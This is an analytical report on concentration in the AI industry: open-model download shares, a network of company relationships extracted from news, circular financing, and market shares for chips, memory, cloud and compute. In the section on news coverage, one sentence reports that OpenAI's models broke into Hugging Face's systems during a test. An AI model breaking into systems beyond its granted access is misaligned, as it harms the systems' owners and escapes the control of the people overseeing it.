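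Hosted use of open models on OpenRouter became less concentrated in late 2025, while Qwen's share of new derivatives was growing. DeepSeek had 75.6% of open-model tokens in June 2025, so the effective number of developers was below 1.8. By January 2026 the effective number was at least 3.8. The evidence supports the claim that leading developers can lose their position within a year or two, but not the stronger claim of a cycle. Whether a period of wider participation comes between one leader and the next depends on the type of model and the measure.

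### Figures since March 2026

Qwen's lead kept growing after the period covered by Lambert and Brand's data. eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* cites Hugging Face's August report, which counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on the site in the first seven months of 2026. Google had 418 million and Meta had 227 million. Qwen's average of 292 million a month is nearly twice the 153.6 million that Lambert and Brand found for February, although Hugging Face may have included more models.

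Alibaba's own total was 3 billion Qwen downloads. Fortune (2026) says these came from the previous six months, while eWeek says they are cumulative across all platforms. The cumulative figure is more plausible because Lambert and Brand count roughly 700 million downloads by the end of 2025, and adding 2.045 billion gives about 2.7 billion on Hugging Face alone.

Counts of Qwen's derivatives depend on the definition. Hugging Face's spring report counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. The August report counted 151,448, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that month. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), put the total at over 170,000 by the end of November. That is close to what the August report's rate of 180 to 210 new derivatives a day would produce.

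These totals also allow a check on the effective number of two. Google had 82,506 derivatives in August, and Meta had about 58,000. Counting the largest developers alone, the effective number of base developers is 2.6, and including the many smaller ones raises it. The accumulated stock of derivatives is therefore less concentrated than the new ones were in February 2026, as expected when the leader has been gaining share.

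The August report also found that 1.5% of models had 99.2% of downloads and that 85.6% had fewer than 200 total downloads each, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The second figure doesn't fit with earlier ones, because it implies that only about 426,000 of the 2.96 million models had 200 or more downloads, half as many as Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier. Hundreds of thousands of established models are unlikely to have disappeared, so the two counts probably use different definitions.

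Hugging Face's spring report has a similar problem in its statement that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for a sample of 2,875 models, each of which was among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. The spring report seems to apply the larger group's share to only 200 models, which makes downloads look far more concentrated than they are.

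According to the summary of the August report, most open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or converted versions of Chinese models. Whether analysts credit these models to their American uploaders or to the Chinese developers of the base models could therefore determine which country leads among the largest models.

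According to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, the six most popular models on OpenRouter in mid-2026 all came from Chinese organizations. The article names Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, but not Alibaba. So hosted use of open models was still concentrated by country, but spread across several developers.

### What happens if Qwen closes

On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights closed. This is a smaller change than Stan (2026) suggests in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, which contrasts the release with earlier Qwen flagships. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, was the first Max model with open weights, according to a Korean developer forum's summary, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba also plans to release smaller Qwen4 models openly.

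Existing derivatives will keep working, because Alibaba can't delete weights that other people have already downloaded. Their developers can't build on Qwen4-Max, but most probably didn't want a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Qwen's popularity comes from much smaller models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, about the same as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three Chinese developers combined. If the smaller Qwen4 models do appear, little may change for people who make derivatives.

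Companies that need the largest model are more exposed. Any hosting firm with enough computing power can run Qwen3.8-Max, so a customer who dislikes one host's price or terms can switch to another. Qwen4-Max is available only through Alibaba's own services, so its customers depend on Alibaba for continued access as well as for the original training.

Download counts would not show this dependence. If customers switch from an open Qwen model to Qwen4-Max, Qwen's share on Hugging Face may fall even as more companies come to rely on Alibaba. Anyone using downloads to track the company's influence would also need to count API use, including for closed models.

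Meta's decline gives some idea of what might happen if Alibaba closed its smaller models as well. Llama's share of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Its share of new derivatives fell more slowly, from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. Its cumulative downloads kept growing, from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million the following March. Customers who only send requests to a model can switch quickly, while people who have fine-tuned its weights or built it into their software have more work to redo.

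*8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published on Interconnects, where Lambert writes, predicts that Qwen's advantage will take at least a year to disappear. Llama's downloads support that estimate, but its share of derivatives suggests that new projects could move to other models sooner. The monthly share of new derivatives would therefore be a better early warning than total downloads, which would keep rising for some time after developers began to choose alternatives.

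## Mapping the companies behind AI from public documents

Downloads don't show which companies rely on a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, or on someone else's chips, cloud capacity or investment. No site keeps a public record of these relationships, so anyone mapping them has to gather them from press releases, company blogs and news articles. Cen and colleagues used a language model to gather them from documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026. Their filtered network has 4,520 organizations and 37,472 links.

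### From articles to links

Cen and colleagues started with 36 "seeds", mostly developers of large general-purpose models. For each seed and each month, a program searched Google for the name together with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". Two searches covered the whole web and returned up to 15 results each. Six more covered only TechCrunch, VentureBeat or Yahoo Finance and returned up to five each, for a maximum of 60 results per seed each month.

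The language model read each page twice and recorded every relationship it found between two named actors. For example, one record from a September 2023 TechCrunch article about Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic lists the type of relationship (investment), the status (established), the direction (from Amazon to Anthropic) and the supporting passage. Many articles also mention companies that aren't seeds, so the network grew from 36 names to thousands.

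The researchers removed individual people, relationships that had ended, and relationship types such as competition and public statements. This left 100,079 records with 15,406 different names. Merging variants of the same name reduced these to 9,699 actors. The researchers then dropped actors with fewer than three records, which left 4,520. This removed more than half of the actors but only about 8% of the records.

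Finally, they combined records that had the same pair of actors, type, direction and month. A link therefore means that at least one document reported the relationship in that month. Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment link in all 48 months, a partnership link in 47 and a supply link in 39, or at least 134 links in total. The 48 investment links count the months in which journalists mentioned Microsoft's investments, not the number of investments it made.

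Cen and colleagues also checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand. They examined the article's title, both names, the type and the status, and confirmed all of these in 45 records. They couldn't check four others, for instance because the page had disappeared, and one listed a completed investment as proposed. One error in 46 checkable records is a good result for a small sample, but a dataset with 10% of its records wrong would do at least this well about one time in 20. The check didn't cover the direction of the links, which matters for several of the measures below. It also couldn't show how many relationships the language model had missed.

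### Five ways to be central

Suppose a foundry makes chips for one chip designer, which sells them to five cloud firms. The arrows run from supplier to customer. Which of these companies is the most central depends on the measure:

- Degree is an actor's number of links. It answers the question of who has the most recorded relationships.
- Betweenness identifies actors that connect others. For each pair of other actors, find the fraction of the shortest paths between them that pass through this one, then average over all pairs.
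- PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, identifies actors that receive arrows from important actors. The score of actor v is P(v) = (1 − d)/n + d × (sum of P(u)/k(u) over every u with an arrow to v). Here n is the number of actors, k(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and d is usually 0.85.
- Two-hop descendants are an actor's customers and its customers' customers. Their number gives a rough idea of how many others a problem could reach in two steps.
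- SpringRank estimates how far upstream an actor is. It treats each arrow as a spring that tries to hold the supplier one level above the customer, and chooses the scores s that minimize the sum of (s(u) − s(v) − 1)² over all arrows from u to v.

| Measure | Foundry | Designer | Each cloud firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| PageRank (foundry = 1) | 1 | 1.85 | 1.31 |
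| Two-hop descendants | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| SpringRank (cloud firms = 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The foundry has only one customer, so it scores poorly on degree, betweenness and PageRank, but everyone else in the example depends on it. SpringRank also works when there are loops. If three companies supply one another in a circle, it gives all three the same score.

The real network has different leaders too. These figures cover established relationships such as supply, investment, ownership and partnership:

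| Company | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Two-hop descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 | 0.044 | 1,773 |
| Nvidia | 1,163 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 | 0.034 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 1,598 |
| Amazon | 522 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 1,660 |
| Snowflake | 481 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 1,434 |
| xAI | 206 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 1,173 |

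Google leads on degree and betweenness, but some of its lead may come from how the data was collected. Google had two seeds, DeepMind and Google AI, so the program could collect up to 120 results a month for Google and only 60 each for Microsoft and OpenAI.

Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, has fewer links than Amazon but a higher betweenness. One likely reason is that its announcements name many small partners that appear nowhere else in the data, so every path to such a partner has to pass through Snowflake. The partner may also buy from a dozen companies that no article mentioned, and missing links like these can easily make a company look like a bridge.

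OpenAI has the highest PageRank. Arrows point to whichever company receives the money, chips or services, so PageRank in its usual form tends to favour recipients. For example, Nvidia has about twice as many supply links as Hugging Face (275 against 140), but Hugging Face's PageRank is nearly twice as high. Nvidia mostly sells, while Hugging Face receives models from developers. OpenAI's top rank may therefore reflect its dependence on important suppliers and investors as much as other companies' dependence on it.

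Nvidia has the most two-hop descendants, but only 2.5% more than Google. When Cen and colleagues count only supply links, Google has 1,019, Amazon 1,018 and Nvidia 1,017. The measure hardly distinguishes between large companies, because a single link to one of them adds all of its customers to the count. For example, xAI has less than a sixth as many links as Google but two-thirds as many descendants.

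Many of these descendants also use nothing from the company at the top. OpenAI offers its models through Google's cloud, and Adobe is a customer of that cloud, so Adobe is a grandchild of OpenAI in the network. But the record linking Adobe to Google concerns Google's AI models. Similarly, OpenAI supplies ByteDance, and ByteDance supplies the carmaker Omoda & Jaecoo, whose cars run ByteDance's own model. A lineage graph of models has less of this problem, because a grandchild's weights come from its grandparent. In a graph of companies, the number of descendants is closer to an upper limit on how far a failure could spread.

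Some arrows point the wrong way for this purpose. If an article describes Nvidia supplying software to the South Korean conglomerate SK Group, the arrow runs from Nvidia to SK. If it describes SK building on Nvidia's software, the language model may label the relationship a "one-sided dependency", and those arrows run from the user to the supplier. One record for SK and Nvidia has this label, which makes Nvidia a descendant of SK. The broader network mixes both kinds of arrow, so the figures for supply links alone are more reliable.

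### Who is upstream

Suppliers rank above the best-known AI companies on SpringRank. When the ranking is based on supply links, TSMC has the highest score (1.60) among actors with at least 50 such links. Next are the chip company Groq (1.41), the data-centre and cloud firms Crusoe (1.25), GMI Cloud (1.19) and IREN (1.16), and the chip designer Broadcom (1.14). Buyers have the lowest scores, such as the United States (−0.79), India (−0.74) and US federal agencies (−0.70). TSMC is therefore about 2.4 levels above the United States.

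This order is believable, but a high score doesn't mean that a company is important. GMI Cloud, which is far smaller than Nvidia, ranks above it because most of GMI Cloud's recorded links are sales, while Nvidia's include purchases. ASML has a monopoly in advanced lithography but isn't among the six highest-scoring companies, either because it has fewer than 50 supply links or because its score is lower than Broadcom's. Either way, the likely cause is that articles about AI developers rarely discuss the machines that TSMC buys.

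When the analysis covers only supply links that involve models, Together AI ranks highest, at 0.90. Together AI is best known for hosting other developers' open-weight models, so a lineage graph would place it well downstream of them. It appears to be the source here because companies that sell access to models announce their customers, while a developer whose weights are free to download has no contract with each host and so no deal to announce.

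### Communities and bridges

Cen and colleagues also looked for communities, groups of actors with more links to one another than chance would produce. They used the Louvain method, which groups actors to increase modularity, the fraction of links inside communities minus the fraction expected if the same actors had formed their links at random. The method starts with every actor in its own community and moves actors one at a time into whichever neighbouring community most increases modularity. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process.

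The network's modularity was 0.416, which indicates real but overlapping groups. About 55% of links ran between groups. Investment links formed more distinct groups, with a modularity of 0.549, probably because the same investors often back the same companies together.

A community in the network is a set of actors that often appear in the same stories, whether they are trading with one another or in dispute. Some of the largest communities look like commercial blocs. One has 463 actors, including OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and another has 430, including Anthropic, Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir. But the United States is in the same community as DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The network also includes regulation and legal disputes, and regulation accounts for most of the frequent links between the United States and China.

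Cross-community degree is the number of an actor's neighbours in other communities. It helps identify actors that connect groups with little other contact. Google has a cross-community degree of 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and Nvidia 443. Cen and colleagues use this measure to look for chokepoints and conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies.

The evidence for that is fairly weak. The ten highest companies on this measure are also the ten with the most links overall, in the same order except that OpenAI and Nvidia are swapped. More than half of the network's links cross between communities, so any company with many neighbours will have many in other communities. More importantly, the measure doesn't account for substitutes. Nvidia has by far the most links that concern computing and hardware, at 165, while TSMC has only 27, one fewer than OpenAI. Yet AMD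 and Nvidia could replace OpenAI as a customer much more easily than TSMC as a manufacturer.

The measure is better evidence that the same companies are active in many parts of the supply chain. In a bulletin, the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, also found that many of the largest AI firms, particularly in the United States and China, were expanding into several layers of the supply chain as they grew (BIS, 2026).

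### How concentrated the network is

Cen and colleagues calculated concentration using only established links between companies. A company's share is its share of those links, with each month counted separately.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of top 10% | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83.1 |
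| Supply | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

Computing and hardware is the most concentrated part on every index, followed by models. Data and investment are harder to compare. Data has the lowest Gini, but investment has a much higher effective number, partly because it has nearly four times as many companies.

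The network is less concentrated than the overall figures may suggest. The top 10% of companies have 80% of the links, but that is about 368 companies. The effective number of 51 also suggests that a fairly large group of companies is prominent in the network.

These effective numbers can't be compared directly with those for sales or downloads, though, because every link has two ends. Even a company that took part in every link would have only half of the link ends. If it had thousands of partners with one link each, the HHI would be just over 0.5², or 0.25, and the effective number would be almost four. The lowest possible value for a large network is therefore about four, compared with one for a market. So the 18.4 for computing and hardware indicates more concentration than the same number would for a market.

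The effective number for models, 27.6, doesn't show that coverage of model developers is good. Cen and colleagues infer that it is fairly good because 27.6 is below 36, the number of seeds, and say that a figure above 36 would have been a sign of gaps. But if the documents had covered only the five most famous developers, the effective number would have been much lower than 27.6.

The shares also don't reflect size. A $10 billion supply agreement and a free chatbot trial each count as one link if one article mentions them. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. That is likely for chips, where a few companies make most of the sales, but they can't confirm it with their data.

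### Whether concentration is rising

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as the number of companies grows. They calculated the indices for each three-month period from December 2022 to June 2026. The Gini coefficient and the top 10%'s share fell during 2023 and then rose, which supports their conclusion.

They also report that 1/HHI trended upwards, and count this as more evidence of rising concentration. But 1/HHI is the effective number, so when it rises, the HHI falls and the network becomes less concentrated. Either the text is wrong and the HHI itself rose, or the indices disagree.

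An influx of small companies can raise the Gini coefficient while lowering the HHI. In that case, the claim that "concentration is rising" would be true only if "concentration" meant inequality among companies.

The way the data were collected could also have affected the trends. The limit of 60 results a month applied equally to OpenAI and to less famous seeds. A company that had already reached the limit in 2023 couldn't add more pages later, however much journalists wrote about it, while companies below the limit could. This would tend to lower the HHI over time. Extra coverage of AI also brings in more small companies with only a few mentions each, which tends to raise the Gini. Both trends could therefore appear without any change in the companies' real relationships.

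Dates are another problem. Each event gets the month of the document that describes it, so an article from July 2026 puts the Emirati investment firm MGX's stake in OpenAI in that month, although the funding round took place in 2025. Some document dates are also wrong. One announcement about Google's Gemini 3 model is dated January 2025, ten months before Google released it. A few such errors wouldn't matter much for a four-year total, but they make short-term changes less reliable.

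### Circular financing

In circular financing, a company invests in a customer, directly or through others, and the customer buys the company's products. Quartz (2026), summarizing a BIS report, gives the example of chipmakers and large cloud providers that take stakes in AI developers, which then commit to buying chips or computing capacity over the long term.

Cen and colleagues found a longer chain in their data:

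1. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.
2. G42 was a founding partner of MGX.
3. MGX invested in OpenAI.
4. OpenAI committed to buying an additional $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

This chain shows how closely the companies' fortunes are connected. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, so if OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose both a major customer and the value of its stake. MGX would lose its investment, and G42 would lose its partner in a large data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates. The chain doesn't show that Microsoft paid for its own sales. Microsoft's investment in G42 was less than 1% of OpenAI's commitment, and nothing in the records traces any of that money through MGX to OpenAI.

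A program that looked for loops of arrows would miss the money's route back to Microsoft. The arrow for cloud services runs from Microsoft to OpenAI, in the direction of the service, while the payments run the other way, so every arrow in the chain leads away from Microsoft. To find circular financing, an analyst has to reverse the supply arrows so that all the arrows point the way the money moves.

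An analyst can also mistake a loop of deals for circular funding. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which was preparing training data for Google, whose cloud business agreed to supply Meta. These deals form a loop, but Google was paying Scale AI and Meta pays Google, so none of the money comes back to Meta. The loop is still interesting because Meta bought 49% of a company that handled a rival's data.

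Circular deals can also distort revenue-based measures of concentration. Suppose a chipmaker has $40 billion of sales in a $100 billion market. It invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker's share rises from 40% to 45%, although its own money funded the extra sales. The deal may be legitimate, since the developer gets real chips and the chipmaker gets a real stake in the developer. But the higher share is a less reliable guide to what customers would have bought with their own funds.

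Outsiders often can't learn enough to judge these arrangements. According to Quartz, the BIS warned that companies often disclose the terms poorly and might pledge the same asset as security more than once. PYMNTS's *German Regulator Warns of Risks From Muddied Ties Between AI Firms* reports a similar warning from Nikolas Speer, head of banking supervision at the German regulator BaFin, who called the connections "hard to see into from the outside".

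Public reports can disagree about a deal's size. In February 2026, 31 documents mentioned Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. One described a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, which Nvidia's chief executive said was "never a commitment". Another said Nvidia was close to investing about $20 billion. The network has one investment link for February, regardless of the amount.

### What news coverage misses

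The choice of seeds probably affects the results more than anything else. The 15 companies with the most links in the main ranking are all seeds, as are the top 15 in the ranking for supply links. The rankings still have some value, because Cen and colleagues chose prominent companies as seeds. But the program searched for Nvidia by name every month and never searched for AMD, Intel or TSMC, which it found only in articles retrieved for other companies. Nvidia's large lead in computing and hardware, and the high HHI for that part of the network, must be partly due to this difference.

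Starting from model developers also means that the network becomes sparse further upstream. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and finds that national AI policies tend to focus on familiar end products, such as language models, and overlook materials, chip packaging and networking equipment. A search that starts with the developers of language models is likely to overlook them too. Cen and colleagues' scheme puts everything from processors to robot parts in a single hardware layer.

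Liu and Turobov also show why it would be risky to use this network of companies to rank countries. A link to a company usually doesn't show where the work takes place. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but operations on Swiss territory account for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while operations in Vietnam account for four.

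The sources are mostly in English, and the program ran its searches as if from San Francisco. The records therefore probably omit deals between Chinese companies unless the English-language business press covered them. Yahoo Finance, TechCrunch and VentureBeat together supply about 45% of the records, largely because the program searched them separately. The quality of the other sources varies. A site called Business Model Canvas Template supplied 151 pages, more than either Anthropic's website or Bloomberg.

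About 80% of links rest on a single document for the month in question, and only 8% on three or more. Dropping actors with fewer than three records gives less protection against thin evidence than it seems to, because the language model read every page twice. A company that appears in two relationships in one article can therefore have four records and stay in the network. Requiring at least two documents from different publishers would give firmer evidence, but it would remove most of the links and keep those of the most famous companies.

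The amount of coverage is also a poor guide to importance. Thirty-five documents in July 2026 reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Only one document in the January 2026 data reported a Munich court's finding that OpenAI had infringed copyright, though that finding could affect every developer that trains on similar material.

Combining four years of links also creates contradictions. One supply link records Microsoft's exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, and another records OpenAI offering its models through Google's cloud. Each was accurate when written, but they describe the market at different times. To measure present dependence, it would be better to use only the most recent year of links.

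Individual records are often more useful than the totals because each one has a description and a link to its source. For example, the data include 26 documents on OpenAI's relationship with the discussion site Reddit. The early ones describe a strategic partnership, and a later one reports a licence for Reddit's content, worth an estimated $70 million, that expires in 2027. Someone assessing OpenAI's dependence on Reddit needs that expiry date, which centrality scores don't include.

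The rankings would be more convincing if different seeds gave similar results. Researchers could rerun the program with 36 chipmakers, cloud providers and equipment suppliers as seeds, without changing anything else. If Google and Microsoft still had the most links, their position would probably not depend on the choice of seeds. TSMC and AMD would almost certainly rise, and the size of the change would show how much the present figures understate them.

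## Measuring concentration in chips and computing power

Cen and colleagues' network combines the steps of hardware production in one layer, but market data can separate them. Akimitsu compiled figures for most of these steps in a dataset dated July 2026, though some of the data are older.

| Step | Akimitsu's figure | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML 100%, HHI 1 | Sole supplier |
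| Silicon wafers | Five firms 90% | Unclear, 2021 or 2025 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan 92% | 2021 or earlier |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm 57%, HHI 0.417 | Late 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC 90%, HHI 0.81 | 2025 |
| AI accelerators | One firm 86% | Unclear, 2021 or 2025 |
| Cloud services | Three firms 63%, HHI 0.141 | Third quarter of 2025 |

The study's main text cites a 2021 report by Khan and colleagues for the shares for wafers, fabrication and accelerators (the processors that do most AI calculations). A note to one of its tables labels all these shares as 2025 market figures and cites analysts' estimates for wafers and accelerators. Both cite the 2021 report for fabrication, so the 92% share is probably at least five years old.

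### Machines, wafers and factories

Chipmakers could not replace ASML until a rival developed its own extreme-ultraviolet machines. Memory makers need the machines too, and S&P Global (2026) reports that South Korea's SK Hynix is investing in them to expand. If ASML stopped deliveries, factories could keep using the machines they have, but processor and memory makers would both have trouble adding capacity.

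The five wafer firms' combined share of 90% gives little information about concentration, because the HHI is about 0.16 if each firm has 18% but about 0.81 if one has nearly the whole 90%. Someone who wants to know whether a wafer supplier is replaceable needs the individual shares.

Foundries manufacture chips for other companies. TSMC had 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). The HHI is about 0.53, equivalent to 1.9 equal firms. TSMC's share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Counterpoint Research, another market-research firm, defines the market slightly differently and puts TSMC's share at 73% for early 2026.

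These shares include chips made with older processes, such as those that control power supplies and displays. The shares can't replace the 92% figure, which covers only leading-edge chips and is based on where the factories are, not which company runs them. If TSMC moved production to another country, Taiwan's share would fall and TSMC's would stay the same.

Other companies have the technology but lack the capacity. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had products made with 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. But Samsung's foundry revenue was $3.26 billion in the second quarter, against TSMC's $40.2 billion. If Samsung doubled its output and sold all the extra to TSMC's customers, it would replace about a twelfth of what they buy from TSMC. TSMC's own lines for the two preceding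 generations were fully booked.

TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory. Separate HHIs for fabrication and packaging don't show that the same company leads both, or that one earthquake or blockade could stop both.

### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is fast memory stacked beside the processor, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make it in quantity. Akimitsu's HHI comes from shares of 57%, 22% and 21%:

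HHI = 0.57² + 0.22² + 0.21² = 0.417

These figures match those for the third quarter of 2025 in Lapedus's *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* and the current ones for the fourth quarter in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, the shares were 50%, 33% and 18%, which gives an HHI of 0.391 and an effective number of 2.6.

Buyers can switch between these suppliers fairly quickly. Samsung's share rose from 21% to 33% in one quarter. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that problems with data signals in SK Hynix's newest memory, HBM4, delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. The bank Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung then overtook SK Hynix, with sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion.

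Replacing a supplier altogether would be much harder. SK Hynix had half of the market in the second quarter, and Lapedus reports that suppliers appeared to be sold out for 2026. Samsung and Micron could win orders from SK Hynix, but they probably couldn't fill all of its orders if it stopped producing. With only three suppliers, the HHI can't fall below 0.33, however they divide the market.

Concentration by headquarters country rose instead, from an HHI of about 0.67 in late 2025 to 0.72 in the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, and their combined share grew from 79% to 83% over that period.

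### Accelerators and their rivals

Nvidia had about 90% of the market for AI accelerators in August 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达，"护城河"遭围攻* (2026). That share alone makes the HHI at least 0.81. Nvidia's prices and profit margin are also some direct evidence of market power. Its high-end accelerators sell for about $30,000 each, and its 75% profit margin is around 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's.

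Google and Amazon have begun selling other companies the chips they design. Sales figures may still understate how much these chips matter, because a company can use its own chips in its data centres without selling them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, found that Google owned more of it than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). Google had about a quarter of the world's total. If three-quarters of that was in TPUs, they made up 19% of all AI computing power, so Nvidia could have had at most 81%, before subtracting chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

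Custom chips give buyers more designers to choose from, but they don't necessarily reduce dependence further up the supply chain. Google, Meta and OpenAI all work with the chip company Broadcom on their designs. TrendForce attributes the full order books at the manufacturer TSMC to both custom accelerators and GPUs like Nvidia's. A company that moves from Nvidia to Google's TPUs may therefore change its chip designer but keep the same manufacturer. Google and Amazon also remain major customers of Nvidia.

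The change goes further in China, where Chinese suppliers have passed half of the domestic market, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) summarizes figures for the first half of 2026 that Reuters reported from the research firm IDC. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, for a 34% share. Huawei shipped 572,000, 86% more than a year earlier, for a 28% share. Given the other figures in the summary, the HHI is between about 0.21 and 0.26, equivalent to four or five equal suppliers.

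These are shares of units, so a weak chip counts as much as a powerful one. Nvidia still leads in training the most capable models. As its share declines, another company may replace it as the leader. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that those two companies are set to dominate.

Chinese factories can make some of the new designs, so this shift can reduce dependence on TSMC as well as on Nvidia. Google's and Amazon's chips don't appear to reduce dependence on TSMC. But the shift to Chinese suppliers helps only companies that can buy their chips. A European cloud provider that can't get Huawei's accelerators, or whose customers won't accept them, gains no substitute from the growth of Chinese suppliers, even though that growth lowers the worldwide HHI.

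### Cloud services

Akimitsu's HHI of 0.141 for cloud services matches the sum of the squared shares of Amazon (29%), Microsoft (20%) and Google (13%) in the third quarter of 2025. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives their shares a year later as 26%, 19% and 16%. Both sets of shares come from the research firm Synergy. The newer shares give an HHI of 0.129, equivalent to 7.7 equal-sized firms, up from 7.1. Including the six next-largest providers raises the HHI only to 0.135.

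Synergy's figures cover all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary websites and databases, so they are an imperfect measure of computing power for AI. They also track sellers, who may not own the computers they sell access to. Anthropic entered the top ten in 2026 with 2% of the market, but it rents most of its computing power, mainly from Amazon and Google. Customers therefore have another seller to choose from, but much of the hardware still belongs to the same companies.

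How quickly a customer could replace a cloud provider depends on whether other providers have spare capacity. If they do, the customer mainly has to move its data and software. If they don't, they first have to install more chips, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* suggests takes weeks or months after delivery. New data centres may also need new power stations, and Akimitsu cites research showing that a typical new generator in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection.

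### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's maximum speed by that of the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. A Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit makes different chips comparable, but it doesn't account for differences in memory and software that affect how useful a chip is.

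Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents, after it tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents. The other ownership figures below are Epoch AI's estimates as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The usage figures are medians from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five leading developers.

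| Company | Owned at end of 2025 (millions) | Used by its AI developers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | Not estimated |
| Amazon | 2.5 | Not estimated |
| Meta | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| Oracle | 1 | Not estimated |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.2 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Most of what it uses | 0.6 |

The five largest owners in the table had 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their squared shares sum to about 0.12. If no other owner is larger than Oracle, the HHI by owner is at most 0.14, equivalent to seven or eight equal owners. The HHI by country is at least 0.50, because all five owners are American.

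Epoch AI's estimates group computing power by the nationality of its owners. They don't show how much is in each country, and American companies often build data centres abroad. A government deciding whose companies to regulate would need figures by owner, while one worried about the local electricity grid would need figures by location. The estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China, which makes China's share look smaller than it is.

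Chip ownership and chip use are different measures of concentration. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of the world's total. OpenAI would barely appear in a ranking by ownership, but it probably used slightly more than Google DeepMind. The ranges for the two overlap (1.3 to 2.2 million for OpenAI and 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind).

Use is therefore the better measure of who can train the largest models, and ownership is the better measure of who could be cut off. OpenAI, for example, depends on capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Owners also depend on large tenants for the income that pays for the chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, so losing one of them would hurt Nvidia too.

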